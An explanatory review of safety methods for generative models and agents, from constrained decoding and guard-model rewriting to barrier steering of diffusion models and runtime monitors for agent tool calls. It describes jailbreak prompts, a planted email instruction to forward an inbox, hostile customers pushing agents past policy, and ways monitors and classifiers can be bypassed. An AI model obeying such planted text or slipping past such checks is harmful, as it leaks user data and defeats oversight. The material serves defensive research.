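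The table gives accuracy and average time per example for small Llama models. The last column shows results for the method combined with sequential Monte Carlo, using five particles.

| Task | No constraint | Locally constrained | With corrected odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% (0.8 s) | 56.9% (1.1 s) | 60.8% (5.3 s) |
| JSON documents | 68.3% (2.4 s) | 78.1% (3.8 s) | 90.3% (10.5 s) |
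| Planning goals | 3.2% (1.1 s) | 18.0% (0.8 s) | 52.8% (2.6 s) |
| Text patterns | 57.0% (0.1 s) | 99.3% (0.1 s) | 99.0% (0.4 s) |

The correction helped most on JSON and planning goals. It made no real difference on text patterns or on a fifth task, designing drug-like molecules. Lipkin and colleagues suggest that these two tasks had less distortion because their checks reject a prefix as soon as it has no valid completion. The checks for the other tasks can accept such a prefix, and a model with only one draft must then continue from it.

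### Revising a finished output

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with one complete output from locally constrained decoding and revise it repeatedly. In each round, they keep the output up to some point, regenerate the rest under the constraint, and decide whether to replace the old version w with the new version w′. The probability of replacing it is

min(1, p(w′) · q(w | w′) / (p(w) · q(w′ | w)))

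where p is the unconstrained model's probability of an output and q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current version is w. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard technique in *Markov chain Monte Carlo* sampling.

If each opening in the two-token example has only one safe ending, and every round draws a new proposal from scratch, the proposals start with A and B equally often. The model is nine times as likely to produce the B output as the A output, so the method always accepts a change from A to B but accepts a change from B to A only one time in nine. A's share falls from 50% to 28% after one round and to 10.7% after five.

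Every version obeys the rule, so a developer can stop after any number of rounds. Each round requires another full or partial generation. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used the method to write test files for software that searches other programs for bugs. With these files, the software explored more of those programs' code than it did with files from locally constrained decoding.

### A simpler model that can look ahead

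Software can also estimate c with a simpler model, such as a *hidden Markov model*. This model generates text by moving at random among a fixed number of hidden states and producing one token at each. What happens next depends only on the current state, so software can calculate the chance of a valid ending from every state by working backwards from the end of the text.

Dang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model on two million samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which took a few hours on one chip, and used its estimates to guide sequential Monte Carlo. Accuracy at writing requests to other programs was 69.7% with locally constrained decoding. Sequential Monte Carlo with 16 particles raised it to 71.5% with a small hidden Markov model and 71.6% with a large one. Generation took about three times as long with the small model as with no constraint, and about ten times as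 long with the large one.

Sun and Meel tested harder rules, such as requiring one of several keywords to appear on both sides of a separator word. They had GPT-5.6 Luna grade the outputs that met the rule on a scale of 1 to 4. The table gives their results for the small open model Gemma-4-E2B on 500 tasks, with outputs of at most 64 tokens.

| Method | Rule met | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
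| No constraint | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar (locally constrained decoding) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G (exact calculation with a hidden Markov model) | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM (approximate calculation, Sun and Meel's method) | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

XGrammar and NFA-LM both met the rule on every task, so their quality scores are comparable, and looking ahead clearly improved them. In one example, XGrammar produced a good sentence followed by dozens of repetitions of the word "end". The model had delayed meeting the rule until it had almost run out of space. NFA-LM produced a single ordinary sentence.

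Ctrl-G often ran out of time or memory because it needs an automaton that is in only one state at a time. A rule that the tenth token from the end must be a keyword takes about ten states if the automaton can be in several at once, but about a thousand if it can't. NFA-LM avoids this growth by estimating the chance of a valid ending from random samples. Sun and Meel prove a limit on the error of these estimates relative to the hidden Markov model, but the proof doesn't cover how well that model predicts the language model's own continuations.

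### Rewriting one claim at a time

Those experiments used rules about format, keywords or correctness, which software can check exactly, but no such rule exists for harmful meaning. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) instead uses a guard model to check the reply one claim at a time. A claim is roughly a sentence, and ends when it has reached a minimum length and a full stop or line break becomes likely enough. The guard model then scores the text so far. Unless "safe" scores higher than every type of harm by a set margin, the software deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. If the model gets stuck, the software alters its stored internal state, for example by adding random noise, to make the text more varied.

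Kang and colleagues compared rewriting claims with generating ten complete replies and choosing the safest, using harmful prompts with added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Generating ten replies took more than 40 seconds per prompt. Rewriting claims took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 when the guard model reused its calculations for claims that had already passed, and the resulting replies had lower risk scores. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of rewriting, because rejection sampling could stop at the first acceptable reply and would often need fewer than ten.

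They also calculate an upper limit on the system's average risk, which holds with a chosen confidence, by running the system on calibration prompts, averaging the guard model's risk scores, and applying standard statistical inequalities. If 100 calibration replies all had a risk score of zero, the limit at 95% confidence would be 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. The theorem states a limit on each reply's risk, but the proof covers only the average. In their tests, average risk stayed below the 10% target in every configuration.

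This limit covers only the risk that the guard model scores, so it excludes harm that the guard model cannot detect. It also applies only to prompts like those in the calibration set. Kang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The second is serious for a defence against jailbreaks, because attackers can look for prompts unlike any in the set.

The analysis assumes that every flagged prefix is a bad prefix, meaning that if the guard model flags a reply up to the end of any claim, it would also flag the complete reply. The reply that debunks bleach as a cure would break this assumption if the guard model flagged its first half. The software would then delete that half before the model reached the refutation, even though the complete reply was acceptable.

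### Testing the claim of an exact distribution

Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that, without the added disturbance, their algorithm exactly reproduces the model's distribution restricted to replies that the guard model accepts. The two-token example contradicts this. If each token is a claim, and the guard model accepts both A and B and flags only the unsafe endings, then the assumption about flagged prefixes holds. The algorithm picks A half the time. If an unsafe ending follows, it deletes only that ending and tries again from A until the ending is safe. So 50% of the outputs start with A, but the theorem implies that 10% should.

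The error is in the proof. Let u be the probability that the guard model flags the next claim, and v the probability that the next claim is one particular acceptable claim. The model can write that claim on the first attempt, after one flagged attempt, after two, and so on, so the probability that it ends up in the reply is

v + u·v + u²·v + … = v / (1 − u)

Every term in the proof has an extra factor of 1 − u, so the sum is v. The proof then divides the product over all claims by the total probability of acceptable replies without deriving that step.

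With the correct sum, the algorithm multiplies a reply's probability by 1/(1 − u) for each claim. The theorem would be true only if the product of these factors were the same for every acceptable reply. In the example, the product is 10 for replies that start with A and about 1.1 for replies that start with B, while the correct factor for both is 2. The theorem does hold for replies with only one claim, or if the chance of a flag never depends on earlier claims.

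The distortion can make the output less safe when the guard model makes mistakes. Suppose it misses 5% of unsafe endings and never flags a safe one. After A, 10% of attempts are safe and 4.5% are unsafe but pass, so 31% of the endings that pass are unsafe, compared with 0.6% after B. The algorithm starts with A half the time, so 15.8% of its outputs are unsafe. If it deleted everything and started again after each flag, 4.8% would be unsafe.

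Restarting from the beginning gives the exact distribution under Kang and colleagues' assumption, because a flagged prefix could never have become an acceptable reply. It can also use fewer tokens. In the example, with a perfect guard model, full restarts take an average of 4 tokens, while their algorithm takes 6.6 because it often gets stuck after A. For long replies in which every claim has the same small chance of a flag, their algorithm writes much less text. With 20 claims and a 10% chance of a flag on each, it writes an average of 22 claims, while restarting takes 72. The algorithm's output distribution is also exact in that case, because the chance of a flag does not depend on earlier claims.

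## The case for steering image and motion generators during denoising

A half-denoised picture can't already have broken a rule, as a half-written reply can, because later steps change the whole picture. Many samplers add fresh Gaussian noise at each step, so any final picture remains possible, however unlikely, until the last step. This means no earlier state is a bad prefix, one that makes a violation certain. With samplers that add no noise after the start, the starting noise determines the result, but computing that result requires running the steps.

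The same kinds of model also plan robot motion. A path is a list of waypoints (positions at successive moments), and the model denoises all of them together before the robot moves. For both images and paths, constraining the intermediate states is useful only if it leads to a safe result.

The case for steering is strongest when the model would almost never meet a requirement by chance. If a designer wants a picture of a bedroom with a particular window in a particular spot, a filter that checks only finished images could reject samples forever. Steering can produce the picture in one run.

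### Why safety cannot start at the first step

Control engineers keep a machine within safe limits with a *barrier function* h, which is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. In a sampler whose steps count down from K to 0, the usual rule is

h(xₖ₋₁) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(xₖ)

Here Δt is the length of a step and α is a positive constant, with αΔt at most 1. The closer the state is to the boundary, the less h may fall, so a run that starts in the safe set stays there.

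A generator starts from random noise, which is usually outside the safe set. If each of 100 random waypoints had a 10% chance of falling inside an obstacle, all of them would be clear in about one start in 38,000. To see how the rule handles an unsafe start, suppose x is a single number, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. If the run starts at −3 and αΔt is 0.05, the rule requires x to be at least −2.85 after one step and about −1.8 after ten, so a ten-step run could follow the rule throughout and still end outside the safe set. Requiring x ≥ 0 immediately would force a jump of 3 at the first step, before the model had formed any picture or path.

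SafeDiffuser was an early path planner that applied barrier functions during denoising. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *UniConFlow* that its safety certificate fails at the first step because the certificate assumes a safe start. Other researchers instead describe SafeDiffuser as forcing the path into the safe set by a deadline.

Early corrections can also ruin a path while keeping it safe. The waypoints start at random positions, and the barrier pushes any that are inside an obstacle out by the shortest route, which leaves some on the wrong side. The model later pulls these towards the rest of the path, but the obstacle is in the way and the run ends before they get round it. Every waypoint is outside the obstacles, but the path has a gap that the robot may be unable to cross. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) calls this a *local trap* and counts one whenever two neighbouring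 waypoints are more than a set distance apart.

Each method ran 100 times on a maze with two obstacles. The last row shows the paper's own method, which constrains the path only after drafting it in full.

| Method | Runs with a local trap | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser, three variants | 100%, 72%, 69% | 1.44, 1.44, 1.51 |
| Flow model constrained throughout, three variants | 100%, 12%, 41% | 1.14, 1.40, 1.35 |
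| SafeFlowMatcher | 0% | 1.63 |

Two of the three SafeDiffuser variants kept every waypoint clear of the obstacles, so their main problem here was producing unusable paths. These results come from SafeFlowMatcher's own runs of a competing method, and SafeFlowMatcher defines a trap more broadly than SafeDiffuser does. The 12% result shows that constraining a run from the start does not always trap it.

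### A limit that starts loose and tightens

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, keep the barrier but move the limit. They add an allowance ε to h, large enough at the start to cover the noise and shrinking to zero by the end. With linear tightening,

h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε₀ · t/T

where t runs down from T to 0 and ε₀ is how far outside the safe set the run starts. The rule then applies to h̃ instead of h.

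In the one-dimensional example, ε₀ is 3, so x must be at least −3 at the start, −1.5 halfway through and 0 at the end. In a ten-step run, the limit after the first step is −2.7. If the model's own step would take x from −3 to −2.9, the software adds 0.2. It adds nothing if the model would reach −2.5 unaided.

When the sample has many dimensions, the software calculates the smallest push that satisfies the rule, in the direction that increases h fastest. It draws each step's random noise before calculating the push, so an unlucky draw cannot carry the sample past the limit. A controller for a physical machine cannot know a disturbance such as a gust of wind in advance.

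The push is the smallest that the rule allows, but it may be larger than is needed for safety. In the experiments, α was 0.5 and T was 1, so h̃ could fall by at most about 39% over a run. A run that started at x = 1, which is already safe, would therefore have to end at about 0.61 or above, even though any x of 0 or more would be acceptable.

### What the guarantee covers

Under the central theorem, the final sample is in the safe set, whatever the noise, if the rule holds at every step and αΔt is at most 1. This is because the allowance makes h̃ nonnegative at the start, each step keeps it nonnegative, and h̃ equals h at the end. The safe set can have any shape. In one test, a patch of the picture had to match either of two windows, and different starting noise led to different windows.

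The software enforces only an approximation of the rule, though. It treats h as a straight line over each step, which makes the push easy to calculate. For the window, h is a small tolerance minus the squared distance between a pixel's colour and its target. This function curves downwards, so its true value is never above the straight-line prediction, and any error is towards a violation. If h̃ falls below zero, the rule only shrinks the violation to 1 − αΔt of its previous size at each step, which may not remove it in time. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the accumulated error.

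The 100% satisfaction in the main experiments is therefore a test result and does not follow from the theorem. In one experiment, a robot arm had to push a block into position without jerky movements. The original model exceeded the smoothness limit an average of 14 times per episode. The corrected model never exceeded it in 100 episodes and scored the same on the task, but its planning time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

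Correcting the pictures added about 13% to the running time. The researchers compared 500 corrected pictures with 500 ordinary ones, excluding the window itself. A measure of variety fell from 7.35 to about 6.6, which they attribute to every picture having to suit the same window. The Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, was about 47. Small samples inflate this figure, and without a comparison between two sets of ordinary pictures, it's hard to tell how much of it the corrections caused.

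Another test stopped the corrections partway through a run. Stopping them for the last 5% of the run made no visible difference. Stopping them for the last 30% lost the thin bars between the panes, and stopping them for the last 60% left little more than a dark frame. Corrections during the noisy early steps set the rough layout, but an exact match needed them until near the end.

The one-dimensional example also contradicts the paper's theorem on how far the corrections can shift the model's output distribution, which gives a finite bound on the KL divergence. With some positive probability, the model's own step falls short of the limit every time. The software then places x exactly on the limit at each step, and the run ends at exactly 0. The uncorrected model adds Gaussian noise, so it has zero probability of ending at exactly 0, and the KL divergence is infinite. The error in the proof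 is that it treats the noise as still random after it has been used to compute the correction.

### Correcting a complete draft

SafeFlowMatcher first runs the model without any safety rule, usually in a single large step, to get a rough path. It then refines this path over further steps, with a barrier for each waypoint. This avoids constraining noise, and since most waypoints are already near where they should be, few need a large correction.

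The barrier makes an unsafe waypoint move towards safety at a minimum speed. If the waypoint's barrier value is d below the required level, it reaches that level within a time of

d^(1−ρ) / (ε(1−ρ))

where ε and ρ are constants that the developer chooses, with ρ between 0 and 1. (This ε is unrelated to the allowance above.) If d is 0.25, ρ is 0.5 and ε is 2, the time is 0.5, or half of the correction phase. With ε at 1, the waypoint would need the whole phase. This calculation assumes continuous motion, while the software takes discrete steps. It also leaves out a relaxation that the method allows early on, during which the deadline clock has not yet started.

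SafeFlowMatcher produced a path in 0.023 seconds with four correction steps, compared with 1.208 seconds for SafeDiffuser. It resembles an endpoint filter that repairs a faulty output instead of withholding it. It depends on a good draft, because if the draft takes a blocked route, small corrections may not be enough to move it to an open one.

*SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) leaves the early part of the run alone, then applies barrier rules whose strength grows as c/(1 − t)², where t runs from 0 to 1 and c is a constant. The strength is 4c halfway through and 100c at t = 0.9, so the path must satisfy the constraints by the end. Gadginmath and colleagues criticise earlier deadline methods because such steep growth can cause abrupt steering. They did not test their constricting barrier against SafeFlowMatcher or SAD-Flower, so it is unclear which gives better paths.

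### Detecting an unsafe picture early

A service can also check for signs of an unsafe picture partway through generation and stop the run. Most image generators denoise a *latent*, a compressed version of the picture that a decoder expands at the end. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) converts the noisy latent into a small, rough picture, blurs away some of the noise and passes the result to a classifier. It replaces the usual decoder with a simple linear formula, which cuts the conversion time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and the conversion's peak memory use by more than 97%.

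After 20 of 50 denoising steps, FlowGuard correctly classified about 86% to 91% of pictures from the five image models it had trained on, and 74% to 89% from four others. On two of those four, it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures. Existing classifiers did little better than chance on the same noisy pictures, but they were designed for finished ones, so this is no evidence against checking at the end. It is fairer to compare FlowGuard's own results across steps, where its F1 score rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the last.

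Stopping at step 20 saves 60% of the denoising steps for a picture, but the total saving depends on how many pictures are unsafe. On Stable Diffusion 3, FlowGuard caught 88% of unsafe pictures, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless ones. If 1% of a service's pictures were unsafe, about nine in ten of the pictures FlowGuard stopped would be harmless, and stopping the unsafe ones would save only about 0.5% of all denoising steps. To avoid losing harmless pictures, the service could finish every flagged picture and check it again, but then it would save no steps.

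Early detection is more useful if the software uses it to change the picture. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, examine the *clean-image estimate*, which is the model's current guess at the finished picture. For a flow model that moves from noise at t = 1 to a picture at t = 0, the estimate is

x̂ = x − t · v(x, t, c)

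This is the model's own sampling rule with all the remaining steps replaced by one jump.

The software uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared numerical space, to compare the estimate with a list of banned concepts. If the similarity to any concept exceeds 0.19, it adjusts the numerical encoding of the user's prompt to reduce the similarity, then restarts from the same noise. It can repeat this several times.

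On a set of prompts designed to elicit nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a nudity detector flagged 72.8% of the original model's pictures. Up to five rounds of adjustment reduced the rate to 5.4%. Some methods that edit the model's weights reduced it further, to about 1%, but they damaged ordinary pictures much more.

The method uses extra computation. Ordinary prompts took about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds whatever the maximum budget, while the median for the nudity prompts rose from 1.9 seconds with the smallest budget to 7.1 with the largest. A filter that checks only the final output and redraws rejected ones would also take longer on such prompts, but each redraw would use the same prompt and might fail in the same way. Long lists of banned concepts also caused problems. When Sakurai and colleagues added two cartoon characters and Picasso's style to the ban on nudity, the nudity rate rose from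 23% to 34%, and ordinary pictures got worse.

### Diffusion models that write text

Some language models also work by denoising. A text diffusion model starts with every position in the reply masked and fills in several at a time, in any order. In a model such as MDLM, a word stays fixed once it appears, so a half-finished reply can already contain a violation, unlike a half-denoised picture.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, steer such models away from a list of unsafe example texts. Their starting point is that the model's prediction D is a weighted average of what it would predict from safe training texts, S, and from unsafe ones, U. If β is the odds that the current partial text came from an unsafe one, then

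S = D + β(D − U)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that it came from an unsafe text, so β is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If a word's probability is 0.3 under the model and 0.9 under the unsafe texts, the safe prediction is 0.3 + 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.9) = 0.15.

This equation is exact, but the software has to estimate both U and β from 500 to 1,000 examples. Requiring exact matches would rule out any example that differed from the partial reply by even one word, and soon none would be left, so the software also gives some weight to imperfect matches. The paper's abstract describes steering towards "provably safe regions", but its discussion of limitations says the practical method is "not a safety certificate".

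The gains were modest. On prompts likely to elicit toxic text, unsafe replies fell from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA, a larger model. On LLaDA-1.5, an attack that exploits the way these models fill in several words at once succeeded 29.0% of the time, down from 43.6%. An attack that gives the model harmful text with blanks to fill in succeeded 62.8% of the time, down only slightly from 64.3%.

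Steering also changed how the models avoided harm. LLaDA-Instruct refused 87.4% of plain jailbreak prompts without steering and 6.6% with it, yet the measured rate of harmful answers stayed at about 4%. The model may have given harmless answers instead of refusing, or the automatic judges may have misread a changed writing style. Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may be sensitive to style.

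### When the safe set is a classifier

Obstacles, pixel colours and smooth movements have exact formulas, but violent or sexual content does not, so a developer who wants to steer away from it has to build h from a learned classifier. At best, steering would then guarantee that the classifier scores every finished picture as safe.

Gadginmath and colleagues tried steering during denoising with CLIP scores and other classifiers, and it failed several times. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe pictures a high safety score, so the software did not correct them.

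Steering can also create such errors. Researchers who attack image classifiers look for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's output, often without changing the content. The barrier method makes nearly the same calculation, since it finds the smallest adjustment that raises the classifier's score enough. The generator's later steps may turn that adjustment into a real change in content, but the theorem holds even if they don't.

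Suppose a model produces 1,000 pictures, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier detects 95 of the harmful ones. An endpoint filter would withhold those 95 and release the other 5. Steering would instead alter the 95 until the classifier accepted them. If one in five of these alterations got a picture past the classifier without removing the harm, the service would release 24 harmful pictures, 19 altered and 5 undetected. It could still report that 100% of its output satisfied the constraint.

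Running the same classifier on the finished pictures would not reveal the problem, so a developer needs a different check. Sakurai and colleagues steer with CLIP and measure the results with a separate nudity detector, which also makes mistakes. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to decide how strongly to steer at different points in the run. The network's reward depends on scores from a nudity detector and OpenAI's moderation service, so a low score from either one after training would be weak evidence that the pictures are safe. Human reviewers, or a detector that played no part in the steering, would provide better evidence.

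## The case for checking each agent action against its history

Suppose an agent's job requires it to query a company's customer database and send email. If it reads customer records and then emails them to a stranger, the result is a data breach. A list of permitted tools would not prevent this because both tools are on the list, and a check on the agent's final message would run after the email was sent. A check that compares each proposed call with the earlier ones could block the email.

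### Policies on paths

Maurits Kaptein, Vassilis-Javed Khan and Andriy Podstavnychy make this argument in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, published in March 2026. They point out that access control usually ignores what an agent has already done. It can allow email or forbid it, but it can't allow email only until the agent has read something confidential. They therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs:

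π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including whatever the company has recorded about the agent. P is the path so far, s* is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is information the company keeps about all its agents. The output is the probability that carrying out s* would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only A and the type of action.

One of the paper's example policies gives each data source a sensitivity level. If s* would send data outside the company, the policy returns the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the maximum level. If a customer database is at level 4 out of 5, an external email scores 0 before the agent reads the database and 0.8 afterwards. The software only needs to store the highest level so far, so it does not have to reread the whole path at each step.

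A shared record of agents' actions matters when a violation involves several agents. For example, a bank may have to keep information about pending deals away from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, each may be acting within its permissions, so detecting the problem requires a record that covers both.

The software combines scores from several policies by calculating 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the probability of at least one violation if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65. If they all respond to the same fact, the combined score greatly overstates the risk. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores could together block an action that no single policy would block. They acknowledge that current systems use such scores as severity ratings, since nobody has enough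 labelled data to turn them into real probabilities.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan list an affiliation with Kyvvu, whose product is the paper's reference implementation. The database example shows that some rules depend on history, but the paper does not show that software can enforce such rules without making agents useless.

### Checking a proposed call with a solver

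*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces and tests a system called Agent-C. In the paper's main example, a shop's customer service agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. A customer asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. The researchers first tried this with DynaGuard, a guard model that reads policies written in English. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details.

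Agent-C's language has a "before" rule for such cases. The developer names the call to protect (`get_order_details`), the call that must come earlier (`find_user_id_by_email`), and conditions that link them. Agent-C translates the rule into logic. Slightly simplified, the result is

∀t: callₜ = get_order_details ⇒ ∃t′ < t: callₜ′ = find_user_id_by_email and outputₜ′ = owner(orderₜ)

Before the agent opens any order, it must have looked up a customer by email, and that lookup must have returned the order's owner. Agent-C identifies the order's owner through a read-only function that the shop's developers provide.

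When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and passes the record and the rule to a solver. The solver determines whether any complete run could start this way and still satisfy the rule. If none could, the call would create a bad prefix. Sofia Li's order lookup would be the first call in the run, with no email lookup before it, and no later call can change that. So Agent-C rejects the call before it runs.

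The model then generates another call. With an open model, Agent-C deletes the tokens back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty to discourage the same mistake. With a model available only through an API, Agent-C has to prompt the model again. If several attempts fail, it records an error message for the model to read at the next step. Once the agent has looked up the customer by email, the order lookup passes.

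Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record obeys the rules before Agent-C accepts a call, it still obeys them after the call. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. Agent-C also rejects a call if the solver runs out of time, which keeps the guarantee but may block a harmless call.

Agent-C can also express rules such as "close every file you open", but it can enforce them only at the end of a run, as an endpoint filter would. Opening a file passes the check because the agent could still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state.

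### What the guarantee did to task success

The researchers used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, in which another language model plays the customer. They added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. The table gives their main results for two leading models of late 2025.

| Model | Rules followed, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
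|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The rule-following figures combine ordinary and hostile customers. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of shop tasks with ordinary customers but only 24% of those with hostile customers.

Some of the improvement in task success may come from how the researchers define it, because a completed task counts only if the agent also followed the rules. Averaging the separate results for ordinary shop and airline tasks gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a success rate of 66.1% without Agent-C and 69.3% with it. Both rates are lower than the headline figures, but the gain is similar. Weaker models improved more. Qwen3-32B, an open model, went from 25.5% to 53.3% on ordinary shop tasks, though its average time per ordinary task, across shop and airline tasks, rose from 333 to 480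 seconds.

A score of 100% means the agents followed the written rules, which may not match what the company wants. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. Agent-C's version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so someone else's gift card would pass unless the refund tool rejected it. The identity rule printed in the paper is too strict, because it accepts only an email lookup, while the shop also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode. On its own, the rule would turn some legitimate customers away. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, warns that if a rule overlooks some kind of harm, an audit will only confirm that the agent obeyed a faulty rule.

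### Simpler rules and changing permissions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simpler language, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute a different action, or have the model re-examine its plan. The language has no operator for "earlier", so developers have to program the conditions for rules about history separately.

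Kamath and colleagues wrote the τ-bench policies in AgentSpec's language and compared AgentSpec with their own system, Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B on ordinary shop tasks, AgentSpec raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 38% to 84%, while Agent-C reached 100%. AgentSpec completed fewer of the shop tasks than Agent-C but slightly more of the airline tasks (38.7% against 35.8%). Kamath and colleagues may have written better rules for Agent-C than for AgentSpec.

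A language model can also write the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for robot tasks. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new policy for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then learns that it must summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding permissions to read email and post on Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack permission to messages addressed to that name.

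One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. This instruction might lead the model to update the policy to allow sending email. But before any update takes effect, a solver checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If so, the update needs approval. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically.

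The solver can detect when a policy has become too permissive, but not when it should have become stricter. Suppose an agent starts with permission to read the customer database and send email. After the agent reads the database, the model should withdraw the email permission. If it doesn't, the policy hasn't changed, so the solver flags nothing. Agent-C would apply a fixed rule about the sequence of actions whether or not the model withdrew the permission.

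Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. To represent a careless user, the software approved every request for more permissions. The results therefore show that GPT-4o, the model that wrote the policies, usually wrote good ones, but not how much a careful approver would add. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the agent's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

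### When blocking is guaranteed to work

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, sets out conditions under which a check on each action guarantees prevention. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far, x the next effect the agent proposes, and L the set of permitted sequences. L contains the empty sequence, and if it contains a sequence, it also contains every prefix of that sequence. This makes the requirement a safety property. The proof needs four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice:

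- *Every effect passes through a gate that can hold it.* An agent that can run code might contact a service directly instead of using the monitored tool.
- *The gate handles decisions and effects one at a time.* Suppose an agent may spend at most $1,000 and proposes two payments of $600 at once. If the gate checks both before either goes through, it will allow both.
- *The gate rejects every x that would take the sequence outside L.* It will not do so if the rule contains a mistake or the gate lacks information that the rule depends on.
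- *A rejection, or a failure of the check, always stops the effect.* This does not hold if the software lets a call proceed when the monitor times out, or if the monitor runs in the background.

The proof is by induction. At the start, u is empty and therefore in L. If the gate blocks x, u stays the same. If the gate releases x, the third and fourth assumptions ensure that the extended sequence ux is in L. The completed effects therefore form a permitted sequence after every step.

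Ferrando shows how missing information can break the third assumption. In a small test, an agent needed approval for a particular incident before it could send a report about it. With full information, the monitor blocked all six forbidden reports and allowed both permitted ones. When Ferrando removed the labels that linked events to incidents, approval for one incident also released a report about another. When the monitor received events only from the reporting tool, it had no record of approvals, so it blocked both permitted reports.

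One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies has a similar weakness. It allows a high-risk agent to take an external action if a human approval appears anywhere in its path. Approval for one harmless email would therefore permit every later email. To prevent this, the record must show what each approval was for.

### Attempts and completed effects

Ferrando's proof is about completed effects. If a gate blocks a deletion, the file is still there, but the agent did try to delete it. The attempt belongs in the log but not in u.

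Confusing requested actions with completed ones can disable an agent. Suppose a monitor checks the rule "the agent never requests a deletion without approval". One such request violates the rule permanently, even if the gate blocks the deletion. If the gate blocks every action while the monitor reports a violation, the agent can do nothing more, not even make deletions that a person has approved. A gate that checks the rule against completed deletions blocks the unapproved request but still lets the agent get approval and try again.

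Resetting the monitor after each blocked attempt is unsafe because it could erase a record that someone had granted or withdrawn approval. Ferrando instead suggests keeping the history and judging whether the current request is permitted. A separate monitor can keep the record of attempts.

A developer may still want to end a run after certain attempts. An agent that tries to email the customer database to a stranger may be following planted instructions, and the rules may not cover what it tries next.

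### Holding every effect until the end

Supporters of endpoint checks can reply that software should hold back an agent's effects instead of checking them one at a time. The agent works in a sandbox, a check examines the result, and the software then makes the changes real (*commits* them) or discards them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system and argues that software should check a whole task because separate calls do not provide enough information.

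In the paper's main example, an agent investigates a service failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Cordon, the paper's system, applies file changes to a separate copy of the files. The agent reads from that copy, so it can continue as if the changes were real. Cordon holds the Slack message in an outbox. When the agent finishes the task, Cordon checks all the changes and messages together, then commits or discards them.

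Waiting lets the check cover what a command did as well as what the agent requested. In one test, an agent ran a routine-looking helper program that secretly changed the settings for remote logins. The change wasn't visible in the request, but it appeared in Cordon's copy of the files. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted far more files than the policy allowed. An agent can also correct its mistakes before the check. If it deletes the wrong file and then restores it, the real file is never affected.

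Cordon checks the final state at the end of a run, but its check also relies on the run's history, as Agent-C's does. Cordon records which earlier results went into each file and message, because a summary can reveal a secret without containing its exact text.

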